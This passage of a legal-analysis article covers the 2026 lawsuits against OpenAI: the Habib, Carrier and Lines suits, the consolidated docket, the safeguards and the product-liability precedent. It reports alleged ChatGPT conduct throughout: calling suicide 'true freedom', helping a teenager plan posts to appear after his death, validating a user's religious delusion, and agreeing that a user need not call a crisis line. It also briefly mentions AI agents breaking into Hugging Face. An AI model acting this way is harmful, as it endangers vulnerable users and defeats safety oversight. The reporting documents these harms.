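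*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) gives the filing date as 14 October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit two days later, with SMVLC as co-counsel. The announcement also lists a third firm, McKool Smith, which works only on two other suits, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. It quotes Bergman and Jain, not Marquez-Garrett. English-language reports present Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, as the plaintiff, but the family's statement in Al Jadeed's *عائلة لبنانية تتقدم بدعوى ضد الشركة المالكة لـ chatgpt بعد وفاة ابنها* names both parents, Charbel and Soha.

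### What the complaint alleges

Mathias started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), an unsigned local report. The conversations allegedly changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. Youm7's *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI.. فى لبنان بعد أن تسبب ChatGPT في وفاة* (2026), an Egyptian newspaper's account of the complaint, dates the change to January 2026. The lawyers say ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor, and they say the conversations moved on to Nietzsche, Camus, Epicurus, Schopenhauer and nihilism.

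Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT led Mathias into these conversations "unprompted". He seems to have raised philosophy himself by mentioning the book, so the group presumably means that ChatGPT then steered the conversation towards suffering and death. The log should show who brought up each thinker and how ChatGPT explained them. Camus, for example, asks whether life is worth living and rejects suicide as an answer, so a fair summary of his work would have given Mathias an argument for staying alive.

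Some of the published quotations are weak evidence out of context. ChatGPT allegedly told Mathias that the unexamined life is not worth living, a line from Socrates that is standard in introductions to philosophy. It also allegedly wrote that Seneca, whom the emperor Nero ordered to kill himself, died in "classic Stoic fashion". A history lesson might use similar words. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT called suicide "quiet and dignified", which is much harder to defend as teaching unless ChatGPT was reporting a philosopher's view.

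Charbel Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia, the ancient Greek idea of a life lived well, isn't a dark idea in itself, and the count doesn't separate Mathias's messages from ChatGPT's. What Mathias wrote on the back of one of his paintings is more telling: "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." The idea had clearly become part of how he saw himself, though he could have taken it from a book.

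The most serious exchange took place on 30 March 2026. According to Youm7, Mathias asked ChatGPT at about 2:10 a.m. whether he should end his life, and about six minutes later it replied with words the family translates as "this is true freedom". ChatGPT normally replies within seconds, or a minute or two with a slower model, so other messages may have come between them. If the words answered his question directly, they are as damaging as anything in the Raine or Shamblin logs. If they ended a discussion about Stoicism, they would still be dangerous to give a boy who had just asked that question, but a jury might see them as a failure to follow the conversation rather than encouragement.

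The lawyers say ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. On 22 April, Mathias allegedly told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it helped him. The kind of help it gave would matter less than the request itself, because recognising the danger required no knowledge of philosophy or of the user's age.

Tech Justice Law's announcement doesn't mention whether ChatGPT ever directed Mathias to a crisis line. SMVLC's earlier press release on Amaurie Lacey left out that ChatGPT had given him one, so the omission here is only weak evidence that ChatGPT never did so for Mathias.

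The family describes Mathias as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and Tech Justice Law says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This makes it harder for OpenAI to use the argument it made about Adam Raine, who had written of suicidal thoughts going back years. Other causes are still possible, because teenagers can hide distress from their parents and a police inquiry can miss a cause. Focal News reports that the Lebanese Internal Security Forces examined Mathias's devices while his family waited three months for information.

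The lawyers and the father also differ on how much Mathias talked to ChatGPT about these subjects. Bergman describes "months of philosophical conversations", while Charbel Habib says there were "a few conversations" over three months. If the father is right, the tendency of safeguards to weaken in long conversations may explain less here than in the Shamblin case.

### The model and the account

Tech Justice Law's announcement doesn't name the model Mathias used, but the dates narrow it down. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 but kept GPT-4o available to paying customers after users protested. It withdrew GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on 13 February 2026, before the exchange of 30 March. Mathias could have used GPT-4o in January if he had a paid account and selected it, but in late March and April he was almost certainly talking to a model from the GPT-5 family.

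This fits awkwardly with the coordinated proceeding his lawyers expect the case to join, which Tech Justice Law describes as a way to deal with its claims about "GPT-4o's design and deployment". A successor could share GPT-4o's faults, and OpenAI had made GPT-5 warmer soon after its release. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) reports that users had complained GPT-5's warmth was "muted". But the lawyers would need evidence about the later model to show that it shares those faults.

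How ChatGPT treated Mathias's account is less certain. LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته* reports that the family is suing OpenAI, accusing it of causing his death. The family also alleges that the platform knew his age, which could mean that Mathias entered his real date of birth, mentioned his age or school year in a conversation, or used ChatGPT in a way that led OpenAI's software to classify him as a minor. A real date of birth or a classification as a minor should have turned on ChatGPT's under-18 settings, but a remark in a conversation might not have.

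The date of birth on the account may be wrong. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, and Mathias was 12 for at least part of 2023, the year he started, so he may have had a reason to enter an earlier year of birth. If he did, OpenAI could argue that he misled it, and the lawyers could answer that OpenAI introduced age prediction because it couldn't rely on the ages users entered.

### How the safeguards work

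OpenAI announced most of its new protections in the weeks after the Raine family sued. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes a plan to introduce parental controls within 120 days, and OpenAI released them on 29 September 2025. To link accounts, a parent sends an invitation that the teenager has to accept. The parent can then switch off Memory, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and keep the stricter content rules in place, but can't read the conversations.

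The distress alerts are part of the same system. When OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager with a linked account may be thinking about self-harm, it passes the case to a small team of trained reviewers. If they judge the danger serious, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The alerts fill a gap that Megan Garcia had described to the Senate when she discussed Character.AI, which had no way to tell an adult. But they work only if the accounts are linked, because OpenAI otherwise does not know who a teenager's parents are.

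Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents on technology, called the controls "a good starting point" in a report by Techsoma Africa. Critics replied that many parents don't know their children use ChatGPT. The Habibs did know, but Charbel Habib told Focal News that they felt their son was "totally safe", and parents who feel that way have little reason to set up controls.

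OpenAI announced age prediction, which is meant to cover families like this one, on 16 September 2025 and began to introduce it in January 2026, with the European Union following later. The software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. According to Biometric Update, ChatGPT is supposed to default to the under-18 settings "if there is doubt". Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can prove their age. Malwarebytes quotes Altman as calling identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" that he considered worthwhile.

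Such estimates are sometimes wrong. If the software examined 1,000 accounts of 15-year-olds who had signed up as adults and recognised 900 of them as minors, the other 100 would keep the adult settings, and they and their parents might not notice. OpenAI could catch more of them by requiring stronger evidence of adulthood, but it would then restrict more adults.

Altman wrote in September 2025 that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with users OpenAI identified as minors, even for creative writing. If a minor had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. Several of the conversations the Habib complaint describes would break the promise not to discuss suicide if ChatGPT had correctly classified Mathias as a minor. The promise to contact parents or authorities is hard to keep for a teenager with no linked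 parent, particularly one in another country.

Routing works on single messages rather than whole accounts. A separate program checks the conversation for signs of distress and can pass a message to a model that handles it better. Routing began in late September 2025. According to Techsoma Africa, OpenAI first used GPT-5-thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to connect a question about Seneca with the same user's question about his own death the night before, but it can't help if the program never flags the conversation as sensitive.

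| Safeguard | Reached users | What it needed in order to help Mathias |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | 29 September 2025 | A parent's account linked to his |
| Distress alerts to parents | 29 September 2025 | The same link, and software that flagged his messages |
| Routing of sensitive conversations | Late September 2025 | Software that recognised danger in talk about philosophy |
| Age prediction | From January 2026 | An estimate that he was under 18, or doubt about it |
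| Retirement of GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | A successor that gave safer answers |

### How well the newer models perform

In October 2025 OpenAI published results for an updated version of GPT-5. An automated test rated 91% of its replies acceptable in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the version released in August. Clinicians who reviewed replies in such conversations found 52% fewer unacceptable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in everyday use, but it shows that failures were still fairly common in the conversations where they matter most. The clinicians agreed with one another on what counted as acceptable only about three-quarters of the time.

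Those figures make it likely that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o when a user talked openly about suicide. They are less informative about Mathias, who talked to later models and whose conversations allegedly approached the subject through philosophy. A reviewer who finds a single reply about Schopenhauer acceptable might object to 50 such replies to a 15-year-old.

Outside tests have been less favourable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. It tested the models before the October update, through OpenAI's service for software developers, which lacks ChatGPT's additional protections. The result is a reason for concern about the model, but it doesn't show what a teenager using the app would have seen. A Washington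 Post reviewer did test the app and wrote that the parental controls "failed my test in minutes", according to Techsoma Africa.

The most relevant outside test of 2026 examined ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. In February, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai reported in *Nature Medicine* that its crisis message appeared unpredictably. The message appeared less reliably when a fictional patient described suicidal thoughts with a specific plan than without one, the reverse of what a doctor would want. In one case it appeared every time until the researchers added normal laboratory results to the description, after which it appeared in none of 16 attempts. The test used invented patients and a different version of the product, but it supports one part of the Habibs' case, that harmless surrounding material can keep a safeguard from working.

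### Missing, not applied or ineffective

If everything in the complaint is true, the failures would have different explanations, and the family's lawyers would have to prove each of them separately.

ChatGPT probably continued the conversation because OpenAI had trained it not to cut off people who talk about suicide, as eWeek reported in the Raine case. OpenAI had therefore decided against the safeguard that the Habibs say was missing. That policy can't excuse a reply that presents death as freedom, which OpenAI's own rules wouldn't permit.

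The alert safeguard seems to have existed but did not cover Mathias. If his parents had not linked their account to his, OpenAI had no number to call. The lawyers can argue that a protection for children shouldn't depend on parents knowing they need it. They could propose that ChatGPT require a parent's contact details before a minor can open an account. If the accounts were linked, the family would have a much stronger case, because the system would have failed to send an alert after a direct question about suicide.

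OpenAI's age-prediction software may have taken Mathias for an adult, or it may have correctly put him under the teenage settings, which then failed to stop the conversations. The second would be worse for the company, because it would mean that the ChatGPT it had designed for children answered him like this. OpenAI's records should quickly show which happened, since the company must store some marker of which settings apply to an account.

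If the quotations are accurate and in context, ChatGPT's replies suggest that an existing safeguard, the model's training, failed. That training applies to users of every age. The request of 22 April is the clearest example, since even an adult who announced posts to appear after their death should have been urgently encouraged to seek help.

### A case outside the GPT-4o pattern

The November 2025 suits alleged that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o despite what Fortune summarised as internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Most of that argument doesn't help the Habibs, because the hurried launch in May 2024 can't explain what a different model wrote in March 2026. Documents and witnesses from that launch may also be of little use. The Habibs' lawyers will need OpenAI's tests of the later model, its data on age prediction and its reasons for letting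 minors discuss these subjects at all.

In return, the case makes it harder for OpenAI to tell any family that it has already fixed the problem. This matters most for the court orders that the Lacey and Shamblin families want, because a death under the new safeguards would give a judge a reason to look at the current product. One death can't show that the safeguards do no good, since they may have helped many other teenagers, whose families would have no reason to sue.

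The Habibs can also use the new safeguards more freely than the other families to prove negligence, because OpenAI introduced them before Mathias died. California law generally stops plaintiffs from proving negligence with a safety improvement made after the injury, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make one. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this restriction doesn't apply to strict product liability. The Raine, Lacey and Shamblin families may therefore be able to cite the safeguards as proof that a safer design was possible, but probably only in their strict liability claims. Altman had also said publicly before Mathias's death that minors "need significant protection", so OpenAI could hardly argue that it hadn't foreseen the risk.

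OpenAI can use the same facts in its defence. A company that has built parental controls, an alert system and age checks can argue more convincingly that it took reasonable care than one with a single hotline message. That effort would count for less under strict liability, which gives OpenAI another reason to contest the product claims. Focal News reports that OpenAI has argued in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, a legal argument that doesn't answer the allegations about Mathias's conversations.

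Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on the day the Habibs did. Bernard and Hendrix write that these suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and even cite its app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings. Those safety claims bear on the Habibs' failure-to-warn claim. Charbel Habib says his son "wouldn't have touched it" if he had known of a risk, and advertising protections for teenagers makes such a risk easier to overlook.

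His objection goes further than his lawyers'. They argue that ChatGPT's safeguards are insufficient, which implies that better ones might be enough. He accepts that AI will help to cure cancer but asks what purpose it serves to let it talk to children. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025. OpenAI would lose more by doing the same, because so many teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork, as Mathias did at first. It could instead limit minors to schoolwork, but that limit would be hard to define, because a school reading list can include Camus, who wrote about suicide.

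Mathias's death in Lebanon also complicates the case. OpenAI could argue that Lebanese law should govern part of it, or that a Lebanese court should hear it, although the company's San Francisco headquarters make the second argument harder. The police file and most of the witnesses are in Lebanon. By 1 December 2026, Focal News was counting the suit among the 33 in the coordinated proceeding and describing the Habibs as the first plaintiffs from the Middle East.

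## How the docket grew from seven lawsuits to 33

The Habibs joined a group of cases that began with the seven suits SMVLC and Tech Justice Law filed on 6 November 2025. Eight days later the lawyers in those suits asked for one judge to hear them together with the Raine case, for a total of eight. Judge Stephen Murphy's order of 3 February 2026 covered twelve cases, and on 1 December 2026 Focal News put the number at 33. The last figure is less certain than the others because it comes from a local news report rather than a court list.

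The count of 33 includes only the cases in one California proceeding. Other people have sued OpenAI in federal court, and several states have sued in their own courts.

### The first seven

The lawyers filed four of the seven suits in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. All seven include claims for design defect and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence, and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The table is based on the lawyers' memorandum, which appears with the San Francisco Superior Court order. The table's last column lists what each suit adds to the shared claims.

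| Person | Age | Alleged harm | Court | Further claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide | Los Angeles | Wrongful death, survival, negligence per se (aiding suicide and manslaughter) |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide | Los Angeles | Wrongful death, survival, negligence per se (aiding suicide) |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide | San Francisco | Wrongful death, survival, negligence per se (aiding suicide) |
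| Joshua Enneking | 26 (see below) | Death by suicide | San Francisco | Wrongful death, survival, negligence per se (aiding suicide) |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles | None |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | San Francisco | None |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | Los Angeles | None |

Four of these seven cases concern a death, and only Lacey's concerns a minor, so Wired's headline about "children's deaths" describes them poorly. It better describes Marquez-Garrett's cases against Character.AI, in which the users were children. Given the ages of the seven people here, remedies such as parental controls and age prediction could have protected at most one of them.

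The memorandum gives Enneking's age as 32 in the summary of his case and 26 in a later list. The lower figure is probably right. Hannah Madden is 32, and her summary comes a little before his, so the lawyers may have copied her age into it. They seem to have mixed up the two cases elsewhere, since Tech Justice Law refers to "Hannah's case" on its web page about Enneking. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also gives 26, but only because it quotes the memorandum.

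### From eight cases to twelve

In January 2026 the court received notice of four more suits. One came from First County Bank, executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The other three had started in Los Angeles, San Diego and Alameda counties.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gave the total as 13, not 12, the day before Murphy signed his written order. The extra case was probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the lawyers had added to a spreadsheet they emailed to the court. Murphy wrote that he had seen no sign of proper notice in that case and left it for the next judge to consider.

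### What coordination changes

Coordination puts lawsuits from different California counties before one judge. To order it, a judge must find that the cases are complex, meaning that they need unusually close management, that they share a question of fact or law, and that having a single judge hear them would "promote the ends of justice". The factors in that last test include the convenience of witnesses, how far each case has progressed, the risk of conflicting rulings and the prospects for settlement. Murphy found in a single sentence that the twelve cases qualified, without discussing these factors one by one.

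Coordinating the cases saves the most work in discovery. Marquez-Garrett and their colleagues estimated that preparing the first eight cases would require depositions (questioning under oath) of at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 lay witnesses, along with terabytes of electronic records. If lawyers in all eight cases questioned the same 20 employees separately, they would hold 160 depositions instead of 20. Coordination saves much less work on lay witnesses, who are presumably mostly relatives and friends, because someone who knew Joe Ceccanti can't testify about Hannah Madden.

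A single judge also decides each shared legal question once for all the cases. This spares the families from winning a point in Los Angeles and losing it in San Francisco, but a ruling against them on one of these questions could damage every case at once.

Each plaintiff still has their own case and lawyers, and has to prove what ChatGPT did to one particular person. The cases don't have to go to trial together. This isn't a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

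The lawyers relied on a 1992 decision about some 600 lawsuits over breast implants. The first judge had refused to coordinate them because the implants, the makers and the injuries differed. An appeals court disagreed, reasoning that shared preparation would still help and that the coordinating judge could split off unusual cases. The ChatGPT cases were easy to join by that standard, because in November 2025 they involved one company and, according to the lawyers, the same version of one product. The argument that the cases share a version has since weakened, as Mathias Habib was almost certainly using a later model when he died. But the breast implant decision suggests that such a difference needn't keep a case out.

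### Who wanted it and who didn't

Marquez-Garrett's clients asked for coordination, and OpenAI filed a brief in support. For the plaintiffs' firms, coordination spreads the cost of experts and strengthens their position in settlement talks. They wrote in their memorandum that companies in mass litigation almost always settle only after a court has brought the cases together. OpenAI can defend itself in one courtroom, and it also got a delay. The company had already asked for a stay, with a hearing due on 19 February, but Murphy's order paused every case and made that hearing unnecessary.

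The Raines and First County Bank opposed the petition. Both are clients of Edelson PC, which is why the Daily Journal attributed the objections to one plaintiffs' lawyer. Murphy's order doesn't give their reasons, but the Raines probably objected because they had the most to lose from a pause. They had sued first, and OpenAI had already answered their complaint. Both plaintiffs probably also wanted to keep other firms from having a say in their cases, which coordination allows. First County Bank's case also differs from the rest because it concerns a woman whom a ChatGPT user killed.

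The memorandum is unconvincing on how far the cases had progressed. The lawyers wrote on 14 November 2025 that discovery had "not begun in any of these cases" and that this made it the ideal time to join them. But OpenAI had sent the Raines discovery requests two months earlier, and Murphy's order allowed for cases in which discovery had begun.

Coordination under California law also can't include federal cases. Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court in December 2025, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected the state case as a reason to dismiss that suit. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and the federal one is about whether it contributed to her son's suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). Two courts will therefore examine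 many of the same conversations and could reach different conclusions.

### Alice Carrier

Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported one of the later lawsuits, which Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick, Canada, filed on 11 June 2026. Her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, had died by suicide the previous July. SMVLC and Tech Justice Law brought the case with Susman Godfrey, a national trial firm.

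According to Carrier's *Complaint*, Alice had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder in high school. She started using ChatGPT in November 2023 to fix computer problems, and by March 2024 she was telling it she felt lonely and unloved. When she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, it told her to talk to someone she trusted, call a helpline and consider therapy. Her mother's lawyers accept that its replies remained appropriate throughout 2024.

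They say the replies changed in 2025 and blame updates that made GPT-4o better at matching a user's mood. In June 2025, after Alice wrote about ways of killing herself, ChatGPT said she needed someone to sit with her in the darkness and added, "Let me be that person." When she said she didn't want to call a crisis line, it allegedly agreed with her. She died on the night of 2 July.

This gives the family a useful comparison, because the same person raised the same subject with ChatGPT a year apart and got very different replies. But it undermines another part of their case. Carrier's lawyers, like those in the earlier suits, allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market in May 2024. By their own account, GPT-4o then became Alice's default model and answered her properly for the rest of the year, so the later updates explain the change in its replies better than the hurried launch does.

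To show how ChatGPT's tone changed after the sycophantic update of April 2025, the lawyers also quote a flattering reply about a quarrel with her girlfriend's mother. But ChatGPT wrote that reply on 21 April, four days before OpenAI released the update.

The lawyers write that Alice knew ChatGPT wasn't sentient, but that the connection felt real to her. A notice that ChatGPT is only a program therefore probably wouldn't have helped her much.

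They left out negligence per se, which all four of the November suits over a death had included. They don't seem to have abandoned the idea, because Tech Justice Law again listed manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide among the allegations when it announced the Habib suit and two others in October.

### Michael Lines

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 and sued on 1 July 2026. His was reportedly the first complaint to focus on how OpenAI's product affects disabled people (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death*). His central allegation is that ChatGPT lacked safeguards and drove him deeper into his delusions (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

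Lines suffered a brain injury in an assault in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. His *Complaint* describes a manic episode on a flight in February 2025, when he got into an altercation with airline staff and the plane diverted to Denver. On 1 March he told ChatGPT that he believed he was Jesus Christ, and it suggested that he might have a spiritual calling. When he said he was worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion", it called doubt "part of the journey".

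That last reply is especially damaging because Lines had begun to question the delusion himself. A friend or a doctor might have got through to him then, but ChatGPT gave him a reason to stop questioning it.

OpenAI can argue that the mania came first. The flight was nearly three weeks before the conversation about Jesus, and people with bipolar disorder can develop religious delusions without using a chatbot. His lawyers say that he was already asking ChatGPT about scripture before the flight, which was unusual for a man who wasn't religious. Even so, they may find it easier to prove that ChatGPT worsened an existing episode than that it started one.

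Because Lines survived, he can tell a jury what he believed when he read the replies and whether a warning would have made him stop. OpenAI's lawyers can question him about the same things, and about his medical history. He has no wrongful death or survival claim, since both require a death, but he does add a claim for negligent undertaking. Under that claim, someone who takes on the job of protecting others, even voluntarily, has to do it with reasonable care. OpenAI would presumably have to defend its safeguards as a job it took on.

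His case also extends the period in dispute. In November 2025 the lawyers had told the court that the harm in all eight cases arose in or after April 2025, but Lines nearly died before that April, and before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew.

### Delusions, medical advice and violence

Three of the first seven plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for delusions, and the Hill and Works suits of October 2026 make similar claims. According to Tech Justice Law, Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both are recovering.

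Other plaintiffs complain of bad medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on parents who say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to stop taking her anti-seizure medicine. Causation may be easier to prove in these cases than in the suicide cases, because doctors can usually explain how an untreated clot or a missed drug affects the body.

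The suits over violence raise the question of what OpenAI owes to people who never used ChatGPT. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, victims' families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). More victims sued in September, alleging that public relations officials had overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the account (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this description of its decisions.

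If the victims can prove it, they will have evidence that people at OpenAI knew about a particular user and decided not to act, which no family in the suicide cases has yet produced. In litigation over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, however, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

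### Clients, fees and the argument over mass litigation

Families have mostly found these lawyers on their own, as Megan Garcia and Cedric Lacey did. Each announcement of a new suit also advertises such claims, and the lawyers who bring them, to other families. By November 2025 the two firms had told the court that they were looking into dozens more claims against OpenAI.

The fee agreements in these cases aren't public. Firms that represent injured people usually charge a contingency fee, so the client pays nothing upfront and the firm takes a share of any settlement or award, often between a third and 40%. The firm normally also pays for experts and records and recovers those costs from the proceeds. A family that settled for $1 million with a 40% fee and $100,000 in costs would keep $500,000. If the family lost, the firm would usually absorb the costs. As a nonprofit, Tech Justice Law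 can also draw on donations.

Business groups have long objected that mass litigation rewards firms for filing more cases. A firm can file many similar complaints, including weak ones, and count on the defendant to settle them all because fighting each one would cost more. Clients may have little control over a deal that covers hundreds of people, and the lawyers can earn far more than any one client.

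The ChatGPT complaints show signs of mass production. In the Carrier and Lines complaints, the lawyers wrote that OpenAI's conduct "directly caused fatal injury within this State", meaning California, but Alice Carrier lived in Montreal and Michael Lines is alive. The sentence would fit Adam Raine, whose family lives in California, so it may have come from an earlier complaint. The mistake is a reason to check the passages that all these complaints share, such as the account of GPT-4o's launch, against other evidence, though it has no bearing on what ChatGPT wrote to Carrier or Lines.

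Defenders of mass litigation answer that few families could otherwise sue. No parent on an ordinary income can pay for 15 experts and the review of terabytes of company records, and a firm that is paid only when it wins has good reason to turn weak cases away. There is some evidence of such screening. About 250 people had contacted Jain's organisation about harm from chatbots, but Bernard and Hendrix count only a dozen suits that it filed against OpenAI with other firms before October 2026 and four more that month. Some of the 250 may have decided not to sue. The docket is also still tiny compared with the more than 3,000 social media suits, so the objection about volume applies more to the size it could reach.

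If all 16 of those suits belong to the coordinated proceeding, they make up about half of the 33. Marquez-Garrett's firm helped start the docket, which now also includes suits that the firm did not file.

### The state suits

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI separately. Florida did so in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite the company's admissions about AI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such agents. The states' claims are much broader than the families', so a state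 could win on privacy or advertising without a court deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a death. Any penalties would normally go to the state.

### The position before Judge Schulman

Murphy decided only whether to join the cases, and Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court now manages them. In August 2026 he approved a leadership team that the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed, with four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. That was a sensible precaution, because the Raines' lawyers had opposed the whole arrangement.

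The lead lawyers will handle the work that all the cases need, such as questioning OpenAI's staff. Courts commonly pay for this work by setting aside a small part of every plaintiff's recovery, so a place on the team can bring a lot of money as well as influence. MLex also lists Microsoft as a defendant in the litigation. Carrier and Lines describe Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the computing power it supplied, but neither is suing Microsoft, so the claims against it must come from other plaintiffs.

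By early December 2026, no demurrer ruling by Schulman or trial date had become public. In proceedings like this, the judge and the lawyers usually pick a few cases to try first, known as bellwethers, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. The plaintiffs would probably want a case like Raine, with a young user and a full chat log, while OpenAI would do better with one involving an adult who had a long psychiatric history.

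The social media cases in Los Angeles took roughly three years to go from coordination to a first verdict. At that pace, a jury would decide the first ChatGPT case around the beginning of 2029.

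## The legal dispute over whether a chatbot is a product

Before a jury hears any of these cases, Judge Schulman will probably have to decide which of the families' claims California law allows. Most of the important claims treat ChatGPT as a defective product. In the memorandum that appears with the San Francisco Superior Court order, the families' lawyers acknowledged "a paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots. Both sides therefore have to argue from older cases about cars, apps, a rock song and a book on mushrooms.

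### From cigarettes to social media

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in the 1950s and lost for about forty years, largely because the companies could argue that people had chosen to smoke. In the 1990s, internal documents revealed how much the companies had known about nicotine and cancer, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Asbestos workers won sooner. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker whose suppliers had not adequately warned him of the danger.

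The Ford Pinto case is closer to the families' claims about GPT-4o. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Jurors heard that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and could have protected it for a few dollars a car. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981). The families likewise say OpenAI knew of a danger and released the product anyway, but they don't yet have evidence comparable to Ford's crash tests.

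Product liability lawyers often call such histories "playbooks", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) adds AI to a list that also includes silica and opioids. The playbook failed when lawyers first used it against an app. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr in 2017 after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to send more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. His lawyers argued that the app was defective because it had no effective way to block such abuse. A court ruled that Section 230 barred his claims because they were really about the fake profiles, which another user had written. An appeals court agreed in 2019.

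A different appeals court allowed a way around this in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in a car crash at very high speed, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast they were going. Their parents blamed the filter. The court held that Section 230 did not apply, because Snap had built the filter itself and the claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted. But alleging a design defect doesn't always avoid Section 230. In 2025 the same court ruled for Grindr against a plaintiff whom the app had matched with adult men when he was 15.

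Bergman's social media cases rely on the distinction in *Lemmon*. The first to reach a Los Angeles jury was K.G.M. v. Meta, and in March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* compares the verdict to the turning point in tobacco litigation. On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". Meta said it expected an appeals court to reverse her ruling.

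The verdict left thousands of cases unresolved. In July the next plaintiff, a teenager from Florida, dropped his suit five days before trial, according to Law360's *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August, and Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement may have encouraged the states that sued OpenAI in October.

### Product or service

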